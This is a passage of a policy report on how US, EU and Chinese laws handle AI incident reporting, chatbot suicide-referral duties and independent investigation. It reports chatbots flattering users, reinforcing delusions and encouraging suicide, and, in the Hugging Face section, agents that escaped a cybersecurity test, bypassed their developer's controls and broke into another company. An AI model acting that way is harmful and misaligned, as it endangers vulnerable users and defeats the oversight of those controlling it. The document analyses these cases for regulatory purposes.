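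As in SB 53's whistleblower rules, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human supervision, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same definitions.

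The reporting deadlines run from different events. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers the incident, so a company might argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the reporting period either at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, but doesn't specify which date applies if they differ. The earlier date makes more sense, because a company could otherwise delay its report by putting off that determination.

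All frontier developers must report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face penalties for not reporting. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) also rules out private lawsuits under the RAISE Act, so a bereaved family could not sue under it over a missing report. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) sets the same limits on penalties and lawsuits, and Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* gives matching figures for the law as signed. California could fine a company just above the revenue threshold at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU could fine the same company €15 million.

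### How the European rules fit together

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. The article sets no deadline in days for reporting a serious incident. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Signatories then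 send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

Under the code, developers should also look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research, and make it easier for users and other companies to report them. These outside sources are useful for chatbots because a user's relatives often notice the harm first.

The reporting duty in Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that marks students' work or screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as both an early-warning system and a way to hold companies accountable, aims that most reporting systems in other industries keep separate. Companies expected the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026, but the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for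 uses such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 will have little practical effect until those dates.

According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, some companies will report to the AI Office instead of national regulators because the AI Office has sole responsibility for their high-risk systems. Hanna's tutoring company might have to report under Article 73 if schools used its app to assess what students had learned, but an app that only helps with homework would probably not count as high-risk.

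### China's rules on content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 14, a company that finds illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. If it finds a customer using the service illegally, it must act against the account, keep records and report the misuse. The rules also apply to companies that provide the service through an API.

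China's reporting duty applies even when nobody has been hurt, so it covers some near misses. But the banned content includes material that threatens state power or national unity, so the duty also serves political censorship. A count of Chinese reports would therefore be a poor measure of how often chatbots endanger their users.

Companies must also run a complaints channel, publish how long they take to answer and tell people the outcome. Hanna's brother would have a right to a reply, which none of the three American laws gives him. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for chatbots designed to act like people. If a user explicitly raised suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

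### One death under each law

Suppose a man talks to a general chatbot every night for five weeks about wanting to die. At first it suggests a helpline. Later it calls his plan understandable, and on the last night it encourages him to carry it out. After his death, his sister finds the conversations and sends them to the developer, a large company whose model exceeds every computing threshold.

In California, New York and Illinois, the developer probably doesn't have to report the death. One death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and encouraging suicide is not on the list of qualifying acts. The sister's lawyer could compare encouraging suicide to murder, but California law generally treats them as separate crimes.

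It is less clear how the three acts would apply if one faulty update had led a chatbot to encourage 51 people to kill themselves. None of the acts defines a "single incident", so this could count as one incident or 51. The developer could still argue that encouraging suicide is not one of the listed actions.

The family's best argument rests on the loss-of-control clause, which requires only one death or injury. The developer had trained the chatbot to discourage suicide, but for weeks it encouraged it, so the company had failed to control the chatbot in the ordinary sense. In AI policy, however, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct or stop a system. This chatbot only answered messages, and the company could have switched it off at any time. The acts do not define the phrase, but California's legislature listed loss of control in its findings beside hacking and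 biological attacks, which favours the narrower policy meaning.

Even on the broad reading, a death is reportable only if the loss of control caused it. A developer could argue, as OpenAI did about Adam Raine, that the user had been suicidal long before he started using the app.

The 24-hour rule applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death. It would not have helped if an employee had read the chats on the man's last night. If the conversation is not a critical safety incident of this kind, these laws do not require the company to call anyone, however obvious the danger.

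If the man had lived in France, the developer should have reported the case under Article 55. A person died, and the word "indirectly" is broad enough to cover encouragement. The developer might object that the model had not malfunctioned, but the definition also covers an "incident". It might also argue that a rule for models with systemic risk concerns only large-scale harm, but this argument is weaker because the definition contains no such limit.

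The remaining question is whether the chatbot contributed to the death. Developers who signed the code must report the death if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that it did. Five weeks of chats ending in encouragement should meet that standard. They would have ten days to report after learning of the model's involvement. A developer that had not signed could dispute how strong the evidence must be and how much time "without undue delay" allows. Article 73 would not apply, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

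In China, the duty to report would depend on what the chatbot wrote. The Interim Measures forbid providers to endanger people's physical or mental health, so a regulator could easily treat encouragement of suicide as unlawful. But Article 14 refers to "illegal content" without stating whether every breach of that prohibition counts. If it does, the company should have reported the messages as soon as it found them, whether or not the man died.

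Hanna's case is more borderline. In Europe, the developer of the underlying model might have to report serious harm to her health if she were admitted to hospital with psychosis, but six weeks of lost sleep and missed lectures might not be serious enough. The developer may also never learn of the case, because her brother wrote to the tutoring company and Article 55 does not require operators to pass reports on.

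### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. METR later investigated the incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic event under SB 53, but this one caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but the clause on loss of control applies only when someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. The strongest case for a mandatory report rests on the clause about deceiving the developer, which does not require anyone to be harmed. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's internal controls, but officials would also have to find that they had used deception and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.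 OpenAI could also argue that the test was meant to provoke hacking. The officials' conclusion is defensible, but it means that a developer can lose control of agents that attack another company and not have to report it to the state.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. The office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about separate break-ins were insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

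Whether OpenAI had to notify the office is disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) expresses more doubt, because the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably caused no serious harm to property. It notes that Commission guidance covers cybersecurity breaches but is not binding.

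A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

The European rule fits the suicide better than the break-in because it depends on what happened to people or property. The American laws depend more on how the model behaved, but they usually require a disaster as well. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November 2026.

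### Why the thresholds are high

California's legislature wanted early warning of disasters caused by the most advanced models. In SB 53's findings, it said it also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day need further legislation. A narrow reporting duty costs companies less and is easier for a small state office to handle.

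The New York State Senate set a lower threshold in the RAISE Act's first text, which defined a safety incident as one of several listed events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The break-in might well have qualified. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the text or replace all of it with California's law. The compromise kept some of New York's provisions, including the 72-hour deadline, but adopted California's definition.

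Requiring developers to report every user's suicide would risk swamping the agency and burying the cases in which a chatbot did harm. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025 would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. The company would also need to find out which of its users had died.

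That is a good reason to require evidence of the chatbot's involvement, but not to wait for more than 50 victims. A rule could cover deaths in which the company has credible evidence that the chatbot encouraged suicide or gave instructions for it. The number of such cases is unknown but must be much smaller than 72,000.

A high threshold misses harm that happens to one person at a time, which is how most known chatbot harm occurs. A model that encouraged one suicide a week could contribute to 52 deaths in a year without its developer having to report any of them. The threshold also excludes near misses, so an agency may not learn of a dangerous flaw until it has caused severe harm. The limit on computing power exempts smaller models, even though a companion app running on one could still tell a lonely user that nobody else understands him.

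Few companies report incidents voluntarily. Rishi Bommasani, who studies the industry's transparency at Stanford, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies his group examined did so regularly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill from SB 315, would have the state accept reports of safety incidents involving large chatbot providers. Some states already have separate laws for chatbots. California's SB 243, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to report on crisis referrals.

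### Reporting to California

The cybersecurity centre of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal that developers use to report incidents and submit summaries of the catastrophic risks posed by models they use internally. In *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES also invites members of the public to report critical safety incidents and promises confidentiality.

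The law requires a report to give the date of the incident, a short description, whether it involved a company's internal use of the model, and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Most relatives would find that last point difficult to explain. The dead man's sister would have to argue, without access to the developer's records, that the chatbot was out of control in the legal sense.

The office must review developers' reports, but it "may" choose whether to review reports from the public. It has no duty to reply to a person who files a report or to ask the developer for its account. The portal still gives that person a government office that will receive their report, which most AI companies don't provide. They could also write to the state attorney general, who can act under other laws.

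Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request. The office or the attorney general may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, and it would protect the private conversations of someone who had died. But it also prevents the public from checking whether a developer reported an incident or what the state did about it.

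The first public summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will combine and anonymise the incidents the office has reviewed, so CalMatters expects it not to reveal which models were involved. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a great deal to keep a company's identity secret, and the summary could be very short in any case. A low number of incidents would not be evidence that chatbots are safe, because most harm from chatbots falls outside the definition.

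### Proposals to widen the duty

In September 2026, GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, published a brief by Zaheed Kara with seven recommendations. Two would expand what developers must report to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Others cover what should happen after an incident, such as independent investigations, preserving data and planning how to fix failures. Kara also recommends testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

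With these changes, the state laws would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The changes would help less with chatbots unless lawmakers also changed the underlying definition. Under SB 53's main test, a near miss could mean an event that almost killed more than 50 people, so one man's suicide would still not count. The simplest remedy would be to follow the EU and require a report after one death or serious injury, as long as there was credible evidence that the model had contributed.

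A reporting law that covers failures found during evaluations would need a limit. In one afternoon, a red team can get a chatbot to give hundreds of harmful replies to simulated users. If each reply required a report within 72 hours, companies would have a strong reason to test less. A sensible rule would cover only unexpected failures that caused harm outside the test or showed a serious flaw in a model already in public use.

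The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University wants incident reporting in New York to cover more than the largest models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a model's computing power is a poor guide to the risks of AI agents. They would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. For a chatbot, the setting probably matters most, since the same model may be harmless when it writes recipes but dangerous when it talks to someone in a psychotic episode.

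They also want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer may never see the conversations. Hanna's tutoring company rents its model, but it also knows things that the developer doesn't. Requiring operators to forward credible reports of serious harm would fix a weakness that all the current laws share. A small company would only have to send the developer the conversation and the family's message, not investigate a psychiatric case.

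Small operators would still need someone to recognise a serious report and a secure way to send private chats, and some might stop storing conversations to avoid the work. A broad duty can also discourage large developers from looking for incidents if the reporting deadline starts when they learn of one. Matias and Zhang think that the RAISE Act already encourages some companies to avoid reporting. They propose making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also note that AI incident reports have no agreed standards, so different companies' reports may not be comparable.

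New York may be able to make some changes without passing another law. The office that enforces the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). The office probably can't rewrite the legislature's definition of a critical safety incident, but it might require developers to submit regular totals for less severe harm. Developers could then report deaths individually when there is good evidence that a chatbot was involved, and submit counts of lost sleep and broken relationships every three months. An agency could handle that volume, although the counts would depend on how hard each company looked for these harms.

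## Chatbot laws and what they make operators report

Under the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois, a developer probably doesn't have to report a suicide that its chatbot encouraged. Separate state laws on companion chatbots do cover conversations in which users mention suicide. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to plan for such conversations and, from July 2027, to send the state yearly figures on how often their chatbots referred users to a crisis service. The figures won't show how often a chatbot should have made a referral, or what the chatbot wrote after a referral.

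### Which chatbots SB 243 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes simple voice assistants and video-game characters that can't discuss mental health or topics unrelated to the game.

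Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection takes that view in *AB 1988* (2026), its analysis of a later bill. But the committee also interprets SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer several chatbots, which might exclude an app with just one. A court may have to settle both points.

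Hanna's homework app is a borderline case. The exclusion applies only if a bot's sole use is as a productivity tool. The tutoring company would call its app one, but Hanna used it for much more than homework.

To offer a companion chatbot, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer the user to a service such as a hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website, so outside testers can check whether the chatbot follows them.

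Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that companies could face lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a glitch that delays a reminder. The requirement to show an injury should stop most such suits.

### How the reporting duty changed

The July 2025 version of SB 243 would have required much more informative reports. By the 4 September version, lawmakers had dropped the audits and both of the original counts, according to two analyses by John Bennett, a legislative consultant (Bennett (2025), *SB 243*; second analysis of *SB 243* (2025)).

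| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Users' suicidal thoughts | Number of times the operator detected them | No count |
| The chatbot's conduct | Number of times it brought up suicide | A description of protocols meant to prevent this |
| The operator's response | No count | Number of crisis referrals, and a description of protocols |
| Outside checks | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | None |

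TechNet and other trade groups had argued that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without making users much safer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) takes the removal of the audits as a sign that state lawmakers prefer disclosure and protocols to closer oversight.

The count of times the chatbot raised suicide was the greatest loss, because it was the only figure about the chatbot's own behaviour. It would have needed a careful definition, because clinicians learn to ask people directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and a chatbot that asked the same question would have added to the count. An independent auditor could have distinguished such questions from encouragement of suicide.

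The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although they no longer have to report the measurement. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law doesn't specify what counts as evidence-based or as suicidal ideation. Two operators could therefore use quite different tests and both comply.

### What a referral count measures

Suppose two invented operators, Alder and Birch, each handle 20 million conversations a year. Alder reports 5,000 referrals and Birch 10,000. The table gives three possible explanations for Birch's higher figure, assuming one referral per flagged conversation.

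| | Alder | Birch, with better detection | Birch, with more users in distress | Birch, with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 22,500 | 10,000 |
| Share detected | 40% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Correct referrals | 4,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| **Referrals reported** | **5,000** | **10,000** | **10,000** | **10,000** |
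| Cases missed | 6,000 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 6,000 |

Birch may have the better detector, more users in distress, or a filter that wrongly flags figures of speech, such as a student writing that a problem set is killing her. The public would see only the row in bold, so the report would be the same for all three versions of Birch, even though the number of missed cases ranges from 1,000 to 13,500.

Missed cases don't appear in a count of referrals, because a chatbot that fails to recognise suicidal thoughts issues no referral. Finding them by reading a random sample of the remaining conversations would be slow. Alder's 6,000 missed cases are about 0.03% of its conversations, so a reviewer who read 10,000 conversations would expect to find three. Testing the detector on conversations that clinicians had already labelled would be quicker.

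The law also counts notifications, not people, so one user who sees a hotline number 50 times could add 50 to the total. A referral doesn't mean the rest of the conversation was safe. In Adam Raine's case, a count would include the 100 or more times OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to help, but not the coaching his family alleges.

Hanna would add nothing to the count, because she never mentioned suicide.

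### AB 1988 and Adam's Law

Assembly Member Gail Pellerin proposed a stronger duty in AB 1988. When a user first expressed a credible intent or desire to harm themselves or someone else, the chatbot would give a warning and offer crisis contacts. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop responding until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. An earlier draft would only have paused the chat for 20 minutes.

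From 2028, operators would have reported every credible crisis expression they detected, the length and circumstances of each pause, and any action they took. Those reports would have been more useful than referral counts, because a moderator can recognise a false alarm. They would still have left out the cases the detector missed.

The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), three committee hearings were cancelled at Pellerin's request in June 2026, including the one listed as final. The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, had argued that human help can reduce the danger within minutes. But if people learn that mentioning suicide will pause the chatbot, they may stop mentioning it.

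California did pass another law, SB 1119, in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and that OpenAI supported it. The law restores independent audits, but only of protections for children. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit children to have their first audit by 2029 and another every two years, send a summary to the state attorney general and publish a shorter summary. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

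The law also gives people like Hanna's brother two ways to report problems. From July 2027, operators that allow child users must let outsiders report incidents that put a child at risk. By 2028, the attorney general must accept consumers' complaints about companion chatbots. But the law doesn't require the operator to answer a report or publish how many it received.

Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively or claiming a special understanding of them. Hanna is 19, so this rule wouldn't normally protect her. But an operator that chooses not to determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. If the tutoring company chose not to determine ages, it would have to limit the flattery in her chats too.

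### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and other jurisdictions (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of several companion apps. They listed 16 safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and harm to children, and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. The requests covered much more than any state's reporting law:

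- Independent auditors would examine the models, and regulators could review the audits. Academics and other outsiders could test models before release and publish without the company's approval.
- Companies would publish a log of incidents and fixes, with target response times such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs. They would also publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy.
- Users would receive prompt notice if they had seen potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional replies.
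- Companies would have a tested procedure for recalling a chatbot if they could not stop dangerous replies.
- Named executives would be responsible for safety, and companies would keep decisions about model safety separate from efforts to raise revenue.

Requiring operators to notify users is the least familiar of these ideas. Under such a rule, the tutoring company would have had to tell Hanna that its chatbot had misled her about physics. She might have dismissed the message as part of the cover-up, but her brother would have had a clear statement from the company to show her.

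The letter could not compel any of this, but the attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing state laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy. They asked for replies by email and did not promise to publish them, so the companies' conduct is better evidence of whether they met the requests than their replies are.

OpenAI was already publishing mental-health test results with new models before the letter. But five months after the deadline, METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The attorneys general had asked companies to give up this kind of control.

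### Lawsuits by the states

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT builds users' trust and then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. Florida had already sued in June. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

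Five of the eight states had signed the December letter, as had Florida, but that doesn't show that the letter led to the suits. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. But a lawsuit lets a state demand internal documents, which could reveal far more about missed warnings than a yearly referral count.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI, one of the companies that received the letter, filed for bankruptcy two days before the eight states sued OpenAI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice that 40 attorneys general filed in the case. Several states had investigated the company after a child's suicide and identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and the states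 fear that a buyer could reverse those limits. A binding order would protect children more firmly than voluntary limits.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test for harm to children, monitor for it after release and make money from engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It is not known to have published any findings on companion chatbots.

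The FTC began a separate investigation in the summer of 2026. It is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and it can seek civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that by mid-October the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The FTC has not specified which conduct it is examining, so it is unclear how much the investigation will cover conversations like Hanna's.

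### Laws in other states and countries

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), Tobey, Carr and Atleson compare the laws that 12 states had passed by September. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. The common requirements that Tobey and colleagues identify do not include regular reports to the state.

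Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further than SB 243 by requiring operators to escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the crisis contacts, the operator must draw on clinical expertise to decide what more the chatbot should do. That addresses a weakness of SB 243, which lets an operator report a referral without saying whether anything changed.

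Definitions also vary. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, subject to exceptions, so their laws would be more likely to cover Hanna's app. A trade group for California's broadband companies wanted AB 1988 to use a narrower definition based on New York's law. A chatbot would have counted as a companion only if it remembered users, asked unprompted questions about their emotions and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that talked with Hanna only about physics would probably not qualify. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products.

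Outside the United States, regulators have tried more direct methods. In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot companies, requiring them to explain how they protect children from harms such as encouragement of self-harm. A regulator that chooses its questions can ask about missed cases. China has proposed requiring a person to take over chats about suicide, which resembles AB 1988.

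### Privacy, cost and incentives

An operator must look for users in distress to count them. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies may therefore have to keep chat logs and make sensitive inferences about users' mental health, possibly against users' wishes and in tension with privacy law. SB 243 bars personal information from the yearly reports, so the greater privacy risk comes from the data the company stores. That risk arose in Character.AI's bankruptcy, when the states had to ask the court to protect private conversations about users' mental health in any sale.

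That is a good argument for collecting less data and deleting it sooner, but a poor one for not monitoring chats at all. A detector can run during a chat and count what it detects without anyone saving the conversation. Checking its accuracy requires some real examples, but an operator could limit these to a small sample with names removed.

SB 243 also gives operators conflicting incentives. A company worried about bad press over a high number of suicide referrals may make its detector less sensitive, while one more worried about lawsuits may show the hotline at the slightest hint of sadness, so often that users stop reading it. Either choice would distort the count. Publishing the detector's error rates beside the number of referrals would make both distortions easier to spot.

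Small operators have the most reason to complain about cost, though how much depends on the duty. Software can count referrals almost for free. AB 1988 would have cost much more, because someone would have had to be available at any hour to review pauses. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four full-time staff. Adam's Law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. That would exempt Hanna's tutoring company, but probably also many of the companion apps whose users are most attached to them. A threshold based on the number of users or the hours they spend chatting would match the risk more closely.

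Federal law could override many of these state requirements. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposal to Congress that would override many of those laws but exempt child-safety rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but if Congress followed that plan, Adam's Law would be more likely to survive than SB 243's protections for adults.

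Companies have a fair case for one national standard, since a chatbot available in 12 states may have to meet 12 definitions. Common definitions would also make the reports comparable. But a federal law that overrode state laws without requiring its own reports would prevent states from collecting the little data they are about to get. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed.

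### What a regulator could do with the numbers

The first reports are due from July 2027, too late to stop a harmful update. They cover the previous calendar year, so a detector that failed in January 2026 might not affect a published figure for 18 months. If the company fixed it by March, the yearly total could hide the failure. Monthly figures for each model version would let a regulator see referrals fall after an update and ask why.

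With two more numbers, the regulator could also tell which explanation of Birch's 10,000 referrals was right. One is the share of referrals that were correct, which reviewers can estimate from a sample. The other is the share of real cases the detector catches, which the operator can measure on a test set:

Estimated cases = referrals × share correct ÷ share caught

For Alder, this gives 5,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 10,000. If Birch has the better detector, its figure is also 10,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 10,000. The regulator would learn that the two companies have the same number of conversations about suicide, but that Alder's detector misses six times as many. The estimate depends on the quality of the test set, because a detector that does well on blunt statements may still miss someone who hints.

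A regulator would also need to know how the chatbot behaved after each referral. Reviewers could grade a sample of those conversations and report how often the chatbot then discouraged self-harm, changed the subject or helped the user plan self-harm. The July 2025 version of SB 243 came closest to requiring this kind of evidence.

California's Office of Suicide Prevention can't demand any of this under SB 243, which requires the office to post the data online but gives it no power to audit or fine operators. The state's public health department told lawmakers that its existing staff could collect and publish the reports. They could plausibly post yearly totals, but they could hardly investigate why one company's referrals had suddenly halved.

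## Independent investigation and the preservation of evidence

When a chatbot harms someone, the company that made it usually investigates the failure itself, and outsiders learn what it found only if it publishes the results or somebody sues. Transport and parts of healthcare have independent investigators, whose job is to find out why something went wrong, not to punish anyone. An investigator like this might have found out why a homework chatbot agreed with Hanna for weeks, if the companies had kept the evidence.

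### How the NTSB investigates an accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident, as it does every civil aviation accident in the United States. The NTSB is an independent federal agency, separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers. The website PolicyRisk calls this separation critical because the FAA's own failures may have contributed to an accident.

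The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it borrows expertise from organisations it names as "parties" to an investigation. NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the rules. The FAA is always a party. The NTSB chooses the others, often including the manufacturer, and admits only people with useful technical knowledge. Lawyers can't take part. The parties check the factual reports for mistakes but have no role in the analysis or the final report. They can propose their own findings, which the NTSB publishes along with the facts.

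Boeing was a party to the Alaska Airlines investigation. In June 2024 the company gave reporters details that the NTSB had not released, so the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to further information.

A year later, the board's members met in public to decide the probable cause. Factory workers had removed the panel for a repair, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. The board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision rather than the workers. It also named the FAA's poor oversight as a contributing factor, which an investigator employed by the FAA would have found harder to do.

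The investigation took almost 18 months. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a usual target of 12 to 24 months. At the end, the board can send safety recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and others, and its staff track how the recipients respond. The board can't write rules, issue fines or force anyone to act, so it depends on publicity and its reputation.

The law also limits the use of the board's conclusions in court. Under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB accident report can be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages. The Code of Federal Regulations applies this ban to the report that contains the board's determinations, including probable cause, but not to the investigators' factual reports. A bereaved family can therefore use the measurements and photographs but has to prove the cause with its own experts, who can't simply repeat the board's conclusions. Mondaq's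 *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge threw out both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

AVweb's *NTSB Accident Investigations* notes criticism that the NTSB excludes victims' families and their lawyers from investigations but lets the manufacturer take part. Excluding families would be a serious weakness in a chatbot inquiry. Unlike either company, Hanna's brother knows when she stopped sleeping and what she was like before.

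### Protected testimony in English healthcare

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has investigated risks to patients since October 2023. It can require people to answer questions and hand over documents, but the law normally bars it from passing their statements to an employer, a professional regulator or a family's lawyer. Anyone who wants the statements usually has to persuade the High Court that the benefit of disclosure would outweigh the risk of deterring future witnesses.

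A nurse who gave the wrong drug can therefore explain that two boxes looked almost identical without confessing to her employer. The patient can still get the hospital's own records in the usual way.

The NTSB protects witnesses less because it usually publishes its interviews, which lets outsiders check its reasoning. For a chatbot inquiry, the English rule seems better, because the support agent who misfiled a brother's message and the engineer who skipped a test could both lose their jobs if their interviews were published. But under that rule, readers would have to trust the investigator's summary of what the witnesses said.

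Staff also have to trust that the body will stay independent. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and care homes. Even if the legal protection survived the move, nurses might become as wary of the investigators as pilots were of the FAA.

### What an investigator of a chatbot failure needs

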